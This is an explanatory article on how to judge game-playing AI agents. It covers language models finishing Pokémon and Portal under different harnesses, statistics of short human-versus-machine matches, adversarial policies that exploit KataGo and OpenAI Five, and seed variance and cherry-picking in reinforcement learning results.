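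To separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, someone would have to run the older models in the newer harness. Opus 4.7 recognised the switches without enlarging the picture, which suggests that its better vision got it past the place where its predecessor had been stuck. Chance may also have played a part. Earlier Claudes had often used a move called Dig to escape from caves when they were confused, and lost their progress each time. Opus 4.7 happened to throw away the item that teaches this move. Some regular viewers thought this was important, while others thought Dig would only have slowed it down.

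Hershey's stream has a big advantage over a launch video because everyone could watch the failures. But each model made its own long attempt in a somewhat different harness, so the failures and the final success cannot be combined into a success rate for any one agent.

### Playing from screenshots alone

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, with a "minimal, vision-only harness". A time-lapse video showed the game from start to finish. According to its caption, the model used raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game. The announcement shows that Fable 5 finished FireRed at least once, but it does not give the number of attempts, the number of steps or the cost.

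The lack of detail matters because developers use "vision-only" loosely. Hu, an independent developer, examined nine of the better-known open-source harnesses for playing Pokémon with language models and found that only one gave the model nothing but screenshots. Some harnesses advertised as using only the screen also gave the model the character's coordinates. In one, the screenshots never reached the model.

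Hu therefore built a new harness of about 800 lines and published the code, the logs and every image the model saw. On each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes and chose which buttons to press. It had no map or route planner. Every 20 turns, it wrote a summary of its progress, which replaced the older images. Hu used a Chinese fan translation of FireRed because that was the copy at hand.

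Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. When it reached the 2,000-turn limit, it was on the next route with a team of three. This supports part of Anthropic's announcement, since the model's getting this far with so little help shows that it can play from screenshots.

Hu goes further and calls finishing the game "a budget question, not a capability question". One badge out of eight is not enough to show that, because the earlier Claudes also made good progress at first, then spent weeks or months in one building or cave late in the game. Anthropic's own video is better evidence that Fable 5 can finish.

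Hu's cost estimate looks low as well. The 2,000 turns advanced the game's clock by only about 19 minutes, and Hu assumes a person takes about 25 hours to finish the game. At that rate, a full game would take around 158,000 turns and cost around $5,800, whereas Hu suggests tens of thousands of turns and low thousands of dollars.

Hu also writes that the game ran in real time while the model was thinking, but the session lasted almost seven hours, and the instructions told the model that the game advances only when it acts. The game quite possibly paused between moves, though that would make little difference in Pokémon, where an idle character is usually safe.

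### How much the models remembered

Hu was ready to report a simple success until reading the model's reasoning. At turn 78, just after choosing its first creature, Fable 5 wrote that its rival was about to pick Charmander and start a fight, and made a note to collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in the next city. None of this had come up in the game yet. The rival picked Charmander on the next turn, and the parcel appeared 141 turns after the note.

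Later, on Route 3, the model recognised an ordinary opponent by his opening line and tried to recall his team, even though Hu had told it in capital letters not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games. It also used the English names of people and towns throughout, although the screen showed only Chinese.

Hu acknowledges that a model's written reasoning may not accurately describe how it reached a decision. Even if the reasoning is inaccurate, the parcel is strong evidence, because the model named the item before it had appeared and so must have learned the name in training.

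A mistake by Gemini 2.5 Pro in Pokémon Blue showed that it was relying on memory of the later remakes. In Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes he wants tea, an item that does not exist in Blue, and Gemini spent many hours looking for it. Before the second run, Zhang told the model to act like a complete newcomer and disregard prior knowledge of the game. According to the *Gemini 2.5* report, it then avoided several errors of this kind, but the instruction may also have kept it from using helpful knowledge at a few critical points. Judging by Hu's logs, such an instruction can reduce a model's reliance on memory but cannot make it play as a newcomer would.

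Hu also tried Fable 5 on Pokémon Crystal, again in Chinese and with the same harness. In 763 turns, with several restarts, it never got past Route 29, near the beginning of the game. It correctly worked out that players can jump down the ledges but not climb back up, and it searched systematically for gaps but didn't find the way through. In FireRed, it had delivered the parcel by turn 278. According to Hu, Fable 5 did worse in Crystal because it remembers FireRed almost scene by scene but Crystal only in rough outline.

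That is plausible, but there is some evidence against it. In *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), researchers asked models 100 short questions about each of four Pokémon games. Two were official games, Red and Crystal. The others were Brown and Prism, which fans made by modifying official games and which have far less written about them. The results were:

| Model | Official games | Fan-made games |
|---|---|---|
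| GPT-5.6-sol | 200 of 200 correct | 58 of 200 correct |
| Claude Opus 5 | At least 92% on each | 8% to 16% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | At least 92% on each | 8% to 16% |

The huge gap between official and fan-made games confirms that models know the famous games very well. Opus 5 also did well on Crystal, so Crystal is a poor example of an unfamiliar game, although Fable 5 is a different model and answering questions about a game is not the same as remembering where to find a gap in a ledge. Fable 5 may have been stuck because Route 29 is awkward to navigate from screenshots, and one failed session in one other game is not enough to settle the matter.

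Memory cannot explain everything in these playthroughs either. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had presumably been trained on the same guides as Opus 4.7, yet they still got stuck for months. The Minecraft agents took hours to act on a well-known fact about the dragon. Gemini once escaped from a trap that no guide could have described. On Pokémon Blue's Cycling Road, a slope keeps pushing the player south, and Gemini could not get off one tile because Zhang's harness limited how quickly it could press buttons. It tried various ways out for four hours before escaping with Fly, a move that players normally use to travel between towns.

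Hu's interpretation fits most of this. The model uses the walkthrough it remembers to decide where to go and what to do next, and uses screenshots and reasoning to carry out each step. A model can remember the plot perfectly and still be unable to push a boulder onto a switch. It might also wander for weeks if it had no idea where the story was going, even if it interpreted screenshots very well.

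The claim that Fable 5 finished FireRed is just as true if the model already knew the plot, just as people who use a guide still finish Pokémon. Remembered knowledge matters when someone uses the result to predict how the model would do in a game that nobody has written about. Hu suggests trying a version of the game with an altered map, where a player relying on memory would go the wrong way.

### Prepared choices and paused games

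Another way to make a game easier is to reduce the number of decisions. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that Jev finished the game in under a week, while chatbots had been stuck for months. Jev only has to pick from a list of choices, and Claude Opus 5 helped it through dead ends. The developer, Mathiesen, streamed the game in *Jev plays Pokémon Red, live*, showing each decision and the odds Jev gave each option. He acknowledges the help on his page in a line of mock dialogue, "JEV only knew where to go next because it had a guide", which leads into an advertisement for his company's software guide.

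Comparing Jev's week with the months that Claude needed is therefore misleading. When software reduces a situation to a few sensible options, whoever wrote it has already done part of the decision-making, and Claude did more of it when Jev got stuck. A good test of Jev's contribution would be to have a program choose at random from the same lists, with the same coaching. Jev's choices would look much more impressive if that program never left the first town, but if it also made steady progress, the lists and the coaching would deserve most of the credit.

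Extra time helped GPT-6 Astra play Portal, a puzzle game in which the player creates pairs of linked doorways and moves through them to cross gaps, press buttons and avoid hazards. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes how an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze connected the model to the game. A modified tool kept the game paused while the model processed screenshots and its character's position, then resumed the game to carry out each sequence of inputs the model sent.

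The model finished after 3,336 tool calls, which would have cost $571 at OpenAI's list prices. The full recordings last about 24 hours, but CozyBlaze cut out the pauses to make an edited video of about two hours. On average, each tool call produced about two seconds of play. The edited video looks something like a competent human playing, and it doesn't show how long the model needed to think between moves.

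The pauses hardly affect whether GPT-6 Astra understood the puzzles, which is the more interesting question about Portal. But because of them, the run is not evidence that it could play at normal speed, when a player may have to place a doorway while falling. The Minecraft agents had less protection. Each had a program running only about 40% of the time, and the world carried on while they read or thought, so monsters could kill them more easily.

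The enthusiast CozyBlaze says that many problems remain and that nobody should treat the playthrough as a benchmark. Portal's levels are the same for everybody, and players have been publishing solutions since 2007, so GPT-6 Astra may well have memorised some of them. Finding out would require a separate test with new levels.

### What a finished game establishes

These playthroughs show that language models can keep a long task on course. When researchers introduced the Minecraft test suite MineDojo in 2022, they listed killing the Ender Dragon from a bare-handed start among their moonshot goals. Four years later, a team of general-purpose agents did it in little more than a day. On VideoGameBench, an earlier benchmark that Hu mentions, the best models played from raw screenshots in real time and completed 0.48% of the games. Fable 5 has now finished a long game from screenshots.

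A finished game is much weaker evidence of how reliable an agent is, partly because these games let players try again. Faldor and colleagues divide the Minecraft run into thirteen steps. An agent with a 90% chance of completing each step on any given try would finish only about a quarter of the time if one failure ended the run. If it could repeat each step until it worked, it would always finish, after about 14 tries on average. An agent with only a 10% chance at each step would also always finish, but it would need about 130 tries on average. Viewers who learn only that both agents finished cannot tell which is more reliable.

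Real steps are less simple than those in the example, since an agent may learn from its failures or lose hours of progress. But the example helps explain how a team that died 605 times could still win. It is also a reason for caution about Faldor and colleagues' comparison with software engineering and business tasks. Programmers can usually rerun a failing test easily, so this kind of persistence should help them, but an agent that sends a payment to the wrong account may not get another try.

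With full logs, researchers can measure things that a run's final result doesn't show. The 2,783 programs are enough to estimate quite precisely how often the Gemini agents' code failed in that world, and the deaths can show which dangers the agents handled badly.

The time an agent takes is also informative. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) measures how many game frames pass before a model wins its first badge in Pokémon Blue. Claude Opus 5 needed 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6-sol needed 283,474 and Grok 4.6 needed 477,140, which is roughly 45, 79 and 133 minutes at the Game Boy's normal speed. The human record is about 11 minutes. A fourth model, Kimi K3, never won the badge. Recording only whether each model won the badge would have missed that Grok 4.6 took about three times as long as Claude Opus 5.

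## Matches against people and searches for weaknesses

In a match, an agent faces an opponent who is trying to beat it, and it cannot replay a game it has lost. Organisers usually announce a match and its length in advance, so the developer can't quietly drop the losses. But the most famous matches between people and machines lasted only a few games.

### What a short match can show

A 4–1 score is weak evidence that the winner is the better player. If two players are equally strong, no game ends in a draw, and no game affects the next, five games can produce 32 equally likely sequences of results. A given player wins all five games in one sequence and exactly four in five sequences, so the chance of at least four wins is 6/32, or 19%. Over 11 games, only 12 of the 2,048 possible sequences give that player at least ten wins, a chance of about 0.6%.

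| Score | Chance that an even player does at least this well | 95% interval for the winner's true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2–0 | 25% | 16% to 100% |
| 4–1 | 19% | 28% to 99.5% |
| 10–1 | 0.6% | 59% to 99.8% |
| 20–0 | about one in a million | 83% to 100% |
| 89–61 | 1.4% | 51% to 67% |

Even a 10–1 score is consistent with a long-run win rate anywhere from about 60% to nearly 100%. Small advantages take many more games to detect. If an agent wins 60% of its games in the long run, a match needs nearly 200 games to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the two sides are unequal.

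Even a score that is unlikely to be luck applies only to the opponents, rules and version of the agent in that match. Someone with a different style might do much better against the agent, and a rule change might remove its advantage. DeepMind changed both the conditions and the program between two matches against Stockfish, and AlphaZero's lead roughly halved. The games in a match are also not fully independent, because people learn or tire as they play.

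### AlphaGo and AlphaStar

In March 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by 4–1. The score alone doesn't rule out that Lee was slightly the better player. According to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an article about later Go programs, everyone nevertheless agreed that human dominance of the game was over. Experts could also judge the quality of the moves, and so learn more than they could from five results.

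*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) mentions that a later program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. That result rules out the possibility that those four players were evenly matched with the program, which AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee could not do for him.

DeepMind presented AlphaStar, its agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, in January 2019. AlphaStar had won ten private games, five each against the professionals TLO and MaNa. It then lost a live game to MaNa. All 11 games took place on one map, and both sides always played the Protoss, one of the game's three races.

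The 10–1 score combines games played under different conditions, because DeepMind introduced the movable camera only for the live game, which AlphaStar lost. As Canaan and colleagues explain, the earlier version could see the whole map except for areas hidden from its units. The camera may have caused the loss, but MaNa may also have learned something from his five defeats, or AlphaStar may have played badly. One game is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

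DeepMind later entered AlphaStar anonymously on StarCraft II's public ladder, which ranks players by their results against one another. AlphaStar had to play all three races against many different people, and it reached grandmaster, the top league (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *VGC-Bench*). This is much better evidence of general skill at StarCraft II than the exhibition was. Because its opponents did not know when they were facing it, they played much as they would against a person and had little chance to look for its particular weaknesses.

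### Dota 2 in exhibitions and in public

OpenAI invited people to look for weaknesses in a bot it showed in August 2017, which played the one-against-one version of Dota 2. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists wins of 10–0 against Arteezy, 6–0 against SumaiL and 2–0 against Dendi, all top professionals. SumaiL called the bot unbeatable. OpenAI kept improving it between these matches, so the scores are for slightly different versions.

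OpenAI then let visitors at a tournament try to beat the bot by any means. The visitors played over 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit. In one, a player repeatedly lured the bot's computer-controlled soldiers into chasing him around the map, until the bot's undefended tower fell. The bot had learned mainly by playing against copies of itself, and OpenAI says situations very different from those in its training could still confuse it. Professionals playing normal Dota would seldom create such situations.

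OpenAI Five, the company's later agent, controlled a full team of five heroes. It lost to professionals in an exhibition in 2018, but on 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match. A team evenly matched with OG would win 2–0 a quarter of the time. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that one such win indicates very high skill but does not prove a broad understanding of the challenges human players can present.

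The match also used a reduced version of the game. Players normally choose from 117 heroes, but OpenAI Five supported only 17. OpenAI also removed items that let a player control several units at once, and hand-written scripts set the order in which the agent's heroes bought items.

The small pool of heroes made it much easier to choose a team. Irpan (2019) calculated that 17 heroes allow about 9.8 million pairs of opposing line-ups, few enough for a program to evaluate every one. By the same formula, all 117 heroes would allow about 45 quadrillion. OpenAI (2019) had tried training with up to 25 heroes, but the agent reached only about the 95th percentile of players and was improving too slowly to reach professional level before the match. The win over OG is therefore no evidence that OpenAI Five could have beaten professionals at the full game.

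From 18 to 21 April, OpenAI let anyone play against the same agent in a public event called Arena, partly to find out whether people could exploit it. OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team abandoned the game, often because it was losing. Without the abandoned games, the win rate was 99.0%.

The losses are more informative than the average. GamesBeat reported that the first human win took 459 games, so a tester who stopped after 450 would have recorded no losses. In total, 29 teams won 42 games. One team won ten in a row, and according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), only three others won three in a row.

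If every team had a 1% chance of winning each game, nobody would have won ten in a row in any realistic number of games. This team seems to have found a way of playing that the agent handled badly. Engadget supposed that the team was fantastic, but that seems less likely because the world champions had just lost twice. An agent can win 99% of its games against the public and still lose nearly every game against one particular team.

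### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Researchers can look for such weaknesses systematically by training a second agent solely to beat the first. Wang and colleagues did this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo learns by playing against itself. The researchers instead trained their agent, called an adversary, on games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as the adversary began to win. When planning a move, the adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's reply, but it could not see the network's internal settings.

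The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. This worked mainly when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead. The researchers stopped this attack by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still make it lose, and then trained a new adversary.

The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture, when it had already lost.

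The adversary's success depended partly on how many possible continuations KataGo examined before each move, which programmers call visits:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, it takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, and it still lost most of its games.

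KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. A single rating for each player cannot describe this cycle, because a rating system ranks players from weakest to strongest and predicts results from the differences between their ratings.

People can copy the adversary's strategy. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have since used the strategy against several more leading Go programs.

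### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. By May 2023 a new version, using only 32 visits per move, won all 50 test games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of 400 games against that version at 4,096 visits per move.

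Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. They examined later versions of KataGo that had practised with rings for longer. They also put another copy through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to attack it and it learned to defend itself. Finally, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's design was to blame. They attacked each program with newly trained adversaries:

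| Defended program | Visits per move | Won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All but one of these adversaries captured rings. The exception, which won 91% of its games, got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo then needed to recapture a stone but could not, because a rule forbade repeating an earlier board position.

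The defences did help. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096 visits. According to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, the 65% win rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. But all the defended programs still made losing blunders that a person would have avoided. The adversary that won 81% needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat.

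The nine-round program lost only a few per cent of its games against the adversaries it had trained with. Testing it only against those adversaries would have made the problem look nearly solved. Tseng and colleagues found that any one fixed attack is easy to defend against, so a fair test of a defence needs an adversary trained after the defence is finished.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, offers an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Rings can differ in size, in the state of the groups inside and outside them, and in many other ways, but they are so rare in KataGo's games against itself that it never learns to handle most of these cases properly. Once each adversary finds one or two cases that work, its training doesn't push it to find more.

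Training an adversary for every weakness is slow, so newer methods try to avoid it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which searches directly for varied game situations that an agent handles badly. MADRID needs no training and works with agents of any design.

### Ordinary play and the worst case

An agent's average-case performance is how well it does against the opponents it normally meets, and its worst-case performance is how well it does against the opponent best able to beat it. One objection to the KataGo results is that they concern only the worst case. Wu estimates that large rings of the dangerous kind arise naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000, so they will rarely affect someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games. KataGo is also still far stronger than any human who plays normally.

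That is correct, but the average depends on who the opponents are. Suppose an agent wins 99.9% of ordinary games and 3% of games against people who know a certain trick. If one opponent in 1,000 knows it, the agent wins 99.8% overall. If half of them know it, the same agent wins about 51%. Once a trick becomes public and winning matters to people, past games are a poor guide to how often the agent will face it.

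KataGo's record against professionals suggested that it understood when a group of stones is in danger, which is one of the first things beginners learn. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reports that its author had been certain such programs had a robust grasp of this. The losses showed that they had learned something that works in nearly every normal game but fails when the stones form a large ring, a flaw that no number of ordinary wins would have revealed.

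One reader of that article objected that people had not really beaten KataGo, since they were using a strategy that a computer had found with a great deal of computing power. Training the program that found it had taken about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and that the match score does not show where their ideas came from. The computing power required affects how soon somebody is likely to find a weakness, but it matters much less afterwards, when a strong amateur can learn the strategy from published games.

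A single loss may not indicate a weakness. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can reach, and they win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a superhuman program for this game that occasionally loses after two moves. White's queen attacks the king from a square Obscuro cannot see, and Obscuro sometimes does not protect the king. Its strategy deliberately includes some of these risks, because a player who always guarded against every hidden threat would be predictable and would lose more in other situations. A beginner could therefore occasionally beat Obscuro by copying those two moves.

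The relevant measure is exploitability, which is how much more often the best possible opponent would beat the agent than it would if both sides played perfectly. In a game that treats both players equally, any opponent of a perfect player would win at most 50% of games on average, so an adversary that wins 97% has found a serious weakness. A low win rate for the adversary is harder to interpret, because a better adversary might still succeed.

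### Pokémon battles

Recent work on competitive Pokémon combines matches against people with searches for weaknesses. In the official tournament format, each player brings six creatures and picks four for a battle, with two fighting at a time. Both players choose moves simultaneously, so a predictable player is easy to beat.

Angliss and colleagues trained agents for this format and tested the strongest against three people. It won all five games against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced one, and some against an expert who had qualified for the World Championships. These samples are tiny. Even if the agent were equally likely to beat the intermediate and advanced players, seven wins in ten games would split at least this unevenly about one time in six.

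The agent had also trained and played with only one team of creatures. It beat a version trained on 30 teams by 92 games to 8 when both used that one team. With four teams that were new to both, the 30-team version won 67 games out of 100.

Angliss and colleagues then trained exploiters, agents that learn to beat one fixed opponent. After 3 million training steps, an exploiter won nearly every game against the agent that had beaten the expert. People who played that agent also reported that it was very strong at first, but that strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row. A few games against an expert who has never met an agent can therefore make it look stronger than it would after the expert had practised against it.

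Yu (2026), in *PokaiTrainer*, tested another agent for the same format on a public ladder, against people who did not know they were playing a program. The agent won 89 of 150 best-of-three sets, half of which it played with more time to compute its moves. Its Elo rating peaked at 1492, on a ladder where new accounts start at 1000. That put it among the top 500 players, but it fell out of that group within ten sets. The agent's two accounts kept returning to between 1350 and 1400, and Yu reports that range, rather than the peak, as the agent's strength.

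The win rate supports the lower figure. The agent won 59% of sets against opponents with an average rating of about 1320, which corresponds to a rating of about 1385. A player whose true rating was 1492 would win about 73%, well above the 95% interval of 51% to 67% for the agent's win rate. A rating fluctuates with luck, so its highest value is a selected result, much like the best score among many versions of a program.

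Another run of 142 sets shows how long luck can last. The agent won 52 of the first 81 sets but only 28 of the remaining 61, including a stretch of 4 wins and 12 losses. Yu checked the program, the teams and the opponents' ratings and found no explanation other than chance. Stopping after 81 sets would have given a win rate of 64% instead of 56%.

Yu also found a weakness that ordinary matches did not reveal. The agent normally uses a search method designed to mix its moves so that no opponent can exploit them. Yu replaced this with a simpler method not designed for that purpose, and the two versions were practically equal over 2,048 games, with the simpler one winning 51.7%. Yu then tested each version against an opponent that could see its strategy and all its hidden information. That opponent won 83.6% of games against the simpler version but 49.6% against the normal one.

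The normal version also showed no sign of weakening during best-of-three sets on the ladder. It won 53% of first games, 51% of second games and 62% of third games. However, three games give an opponent little time to learn, and the results from longer practice are mixed. In private matches, the agent won 27 of its first 36 games against one regular opponent but only 21 of their last 36. Its results against another improved slightly. The opponent with full information had an advantage over these players, but it looked only a short distance ahead. An exploiter trained over millions of steps, like the one in VGC-Bench, might still find a longer plan that works.

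## Repeated training runs with different seeds

A match tests a particular trained agent. It cannot show whether training another in the same way would produce an equally strong agent, because the outcome of training depends partly on luck. To find out, developers have to repeat the training with different seeds and compare the resulting agents.

### How a seed changes an agent

Many game-playing agents learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The agent plays, receives rewards such as points, and adjusts its network to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. At first it acts almost at random. One copy of the agent may discover a useful trick early, repeat it, and get a lot of practice in the situations that follow, while another misses the trick and keeps practising in the opening area. The two then learn from different data, so they act differently and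 their data diverge further.

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this a cascading effect. They trained agents on the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. When they fixed every source of chance, five training runs produced identical agents. They then let one source vary at a time, again with five runs each. The standard deviation in this table measures how far the runs typically fell from their average:

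| What varied between runs | Average final score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 |
| Rounding errors on the graphics chip | 126.5 | 15.7 |
| Which random actions the agent tried | 126.9 | 21.4 |
| The network's starting weights (the strengths of its connections) | 108.6 | 47.4 |
| Which past experiences the agent studied at each step | 132.8 | 8.9 |

Five runs are too few to rank these sources reliably, but even the rounding errors, which affect only the last digits of a calculation, had grown into score differences of about 12% after 20 million steps of play. This sensitivity has causes besides trial and error. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent produced nearly as much variability as all other sources combined.

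The same starting weights can lead to a good agent or a bad one. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, tested whether some starting networks are better than others, using simulated robots that learn from images. They started pairs of runs from the same weights and the same initial experience and let everything else vary. The scores within a pair were almost uncorrelated. This is compatible with the Breakout result, because changing the starting weights still changes the outcome, as does changing almost anything else.

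Bjorck and his co-authors also trained 40 agents on each of five tasks. On a walking task, much of the variation came from a few runs that failed early and never recovered. In the failed runs they examined, the networks produced outputs so large that the robot's actions stayed at their extremes, which left almost no signal for improving them. Preventing this, together with other fixes, cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks to less than a third.

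### An algorithm that seemed to differ from itself

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam et al., 2017) reports ten runs of TRPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged figure learns to run. Only the seed differed between runs. The runs were split into two groups of five, and each group was averaged. A standard statistical test comparing the two averages gave a p-value of 0.0016, which would normally count as strong evidence that two algorithms differ. A researcher comparing a new method with an old one, using five runs of each, could therefore report an improvement that came only from the choice of seeds.

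The p-value is only a rough guide because it averages tests made throughout training. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so even the most lopsided division will occur in about one of every 126 random splits. But many researchers were comparing algorithms on five runs or fewer, and a field that makes hundreds of such comparisons will get some very misleading results.

The problem is much worse for some algorithms and tasks than for others. On a task with a one-legged hopping figure, five runs of TRPO gave a 95% interval of 2,854 to 3,076 for its average score, while five runs of another algorithm, DDPG, gave 607 to 2,370. On a walking task, a third algorithm, ACKTR, scored 44% more than DDPG on average, but the interval for the difference ranged from 81% worse to 112% better. Henderson and colleagues therefore don't recommend one number of runs for every experiment.

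### A hundred runs of each of five algorithms

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) measured how misleading a handful of runs can be. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues tested five algorithms designed to learn quickly, with two to three hours of play per run in each of 26 Atari games. Earlier papers on this test had mostly used three or five runs per game, but they used 100. They trained 18,200 agents in total, counting a variant of one algorithm and extra runs of another. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from this collection to see what researchers with three, five or ten runs might have reported.

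The researchers scaled the scores so that random play counts as 0 and an average human as 1. Papers usually summarised such results with a median. For each game, the researchers averaged the runs, then put the 26 averages in order and took the midpoint between the 13th and 14th. One enormous score cannot dominate the median, but its value depends directly on only two games, and an agent could score zero on its 12 worst games without affecting it.

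Medians from a few runs varied widely. An algorithm called OTR had scored higher than one called DER in published results, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a stable median takes 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough.

They also compared an algorithm called SPR with a hypothetical version of itself whose scores were a fixed percentage higher. When they compared medians, they needed 25 runs per game to establish a 25% advantage and 100 runs to establish a 10% advantage. When they compared SPR with an unaltered copy of itself, two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20%.

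A median from few runs can be wrong on average as well as noisy. Suppose an agent always scores 0.1 in one game and 1.0 in another, and scores 0.05 or 0.35 with equal probability in a third. Its average score in the third game is 0.2, which is also the true median across the three games. But with one run per game, the median is either 0.1 or 0.35, which averages 0.225. For SPR, the expected median from five runs differed from the expected median from 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead over a rival.

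Using the same fixed seeds in every experiment, as some researchers have proposed, would not show whether an algorithm works with other seeds, and the chosen seeds might favour one algorithm. Fixing the seeds also often fails to make runs repeatable. When Agarwal and his co-authors trained DER twice with each of 100 seeds, the first and second scores had little correlation, because calculations on graphics chips can vary slightly from run to run.

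### Summarising a small number of runs

Few laboratories can train every agent 100 times, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend summaries that make better use of a few runs. An invented example shows how they work. Two methods, X and Y, each have four training runs on each of two games:

| | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Method X | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.7, 3.0 |
| Method Y | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 |

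X has a higher ordinary average than Y (0.79 against 0.70) only because of the one score of 3.0.

The interquartile mean pools the scores from all runs and games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Method X's eight scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 3.0. Without the two lowest and two highest, the average is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7)/4 = 0.55. For Y, the middle four are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which average 0.75, so Y is now ahead. On the Atari games, the interquartile mean gave much narrower intervals than the median, and far fewer runs were needed to detect the same improvement.

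A stratified bootstrap interval estimates how much such a summary might change with other runs. A computer draws four scores at random from X's four on game A, allowing repeats, and does the same for game B. "Stratified" means that it draws from each game separately, so every game keeps its share of the scores. It might draw 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 for game A and 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 3.0 for game B, which gives an interquartile mean of 0.625. The computer repeats this thousands of times, and the interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the resulting means. In the Atari experiment, these intervals were about right with ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

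A performance profile is a graph that shows the fraction of runs that exceeded each possible score. Three-quarters of Y's runs scored above 0.5, compared with half of X's, but one of X's eight runs scored above 1 and none of Y's did. The curves therefore cross, and the better method depends on whether a user wants dependable results or an occasional very high score.

The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of one method beats a run of the other on a randomly chosen game. Comparing each of Y's four runs on game A with each of X's four gives 16 pairs, and Y wins 13. On game B, Y wins 9 of 16. Y's probability of improvement over X is the average of 13/16 and 9/16, or about 69%. A tie would count as half a win. This figure ignores the size of each win, and it is not the probability that Y is the better method. If Y were certainly better but only slightly, the probability of improvement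 would be just above 50%, however many runs the researchers made.

Agarwal and colleagues applied this measure to Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. They found that several published improvements had only a 50–70% chance of beating the older method on a randomly chosen game, and one had a 40–50% chance.

The interquartile mean can hide failures. If X's two worst runs had scored zero, its interquartile mean would still be 0.55. Anyone who cares about failed runs should look at the lower end of the performance profile or, with so few runs, at all the scores.

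### Reporting the best seed or checkpoint

Choosing the best of several training runs biases the reported score upwards, for the same reason that choosing the best of several programs does (the winner's curse). If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the best of five runs scores about 123 on average. Henderson and colleagues list two well-known papers that reported only their top runs, in one case the best two or three.

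The same thing happens within a single run, because an agent's score rises and falls during training. Reporting the highest score from many tests during the run takes advantage of both real fluctuations in the agent's skill and luck in the tests. In Nagarajan and colleagues' Breakout experiment, averaging each run's best score instead of its final score raised the result by 12% to 21% whenever anything varied between runs.

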